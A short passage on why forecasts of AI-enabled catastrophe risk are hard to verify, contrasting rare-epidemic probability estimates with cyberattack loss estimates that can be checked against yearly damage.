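That mistake was discovered quickly because someone could run the test that the forecast was about. The estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% are much harder to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% if the first estimate is right and about 86% if the second is. Ten years without one would therefore barely help to choose between the estimates, even though the second is five times the first.

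Estimates of cyberattack risk are easier to check, because cyberattacks cause losses every year. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage tenfold and the damage stays flat, forecasters can find the faulty estimate. For rarer disasters, they can test only the early steps that lead to one, such as whether AI can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. They have to estimate the later steps, including how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die, without a record of losses to check against.
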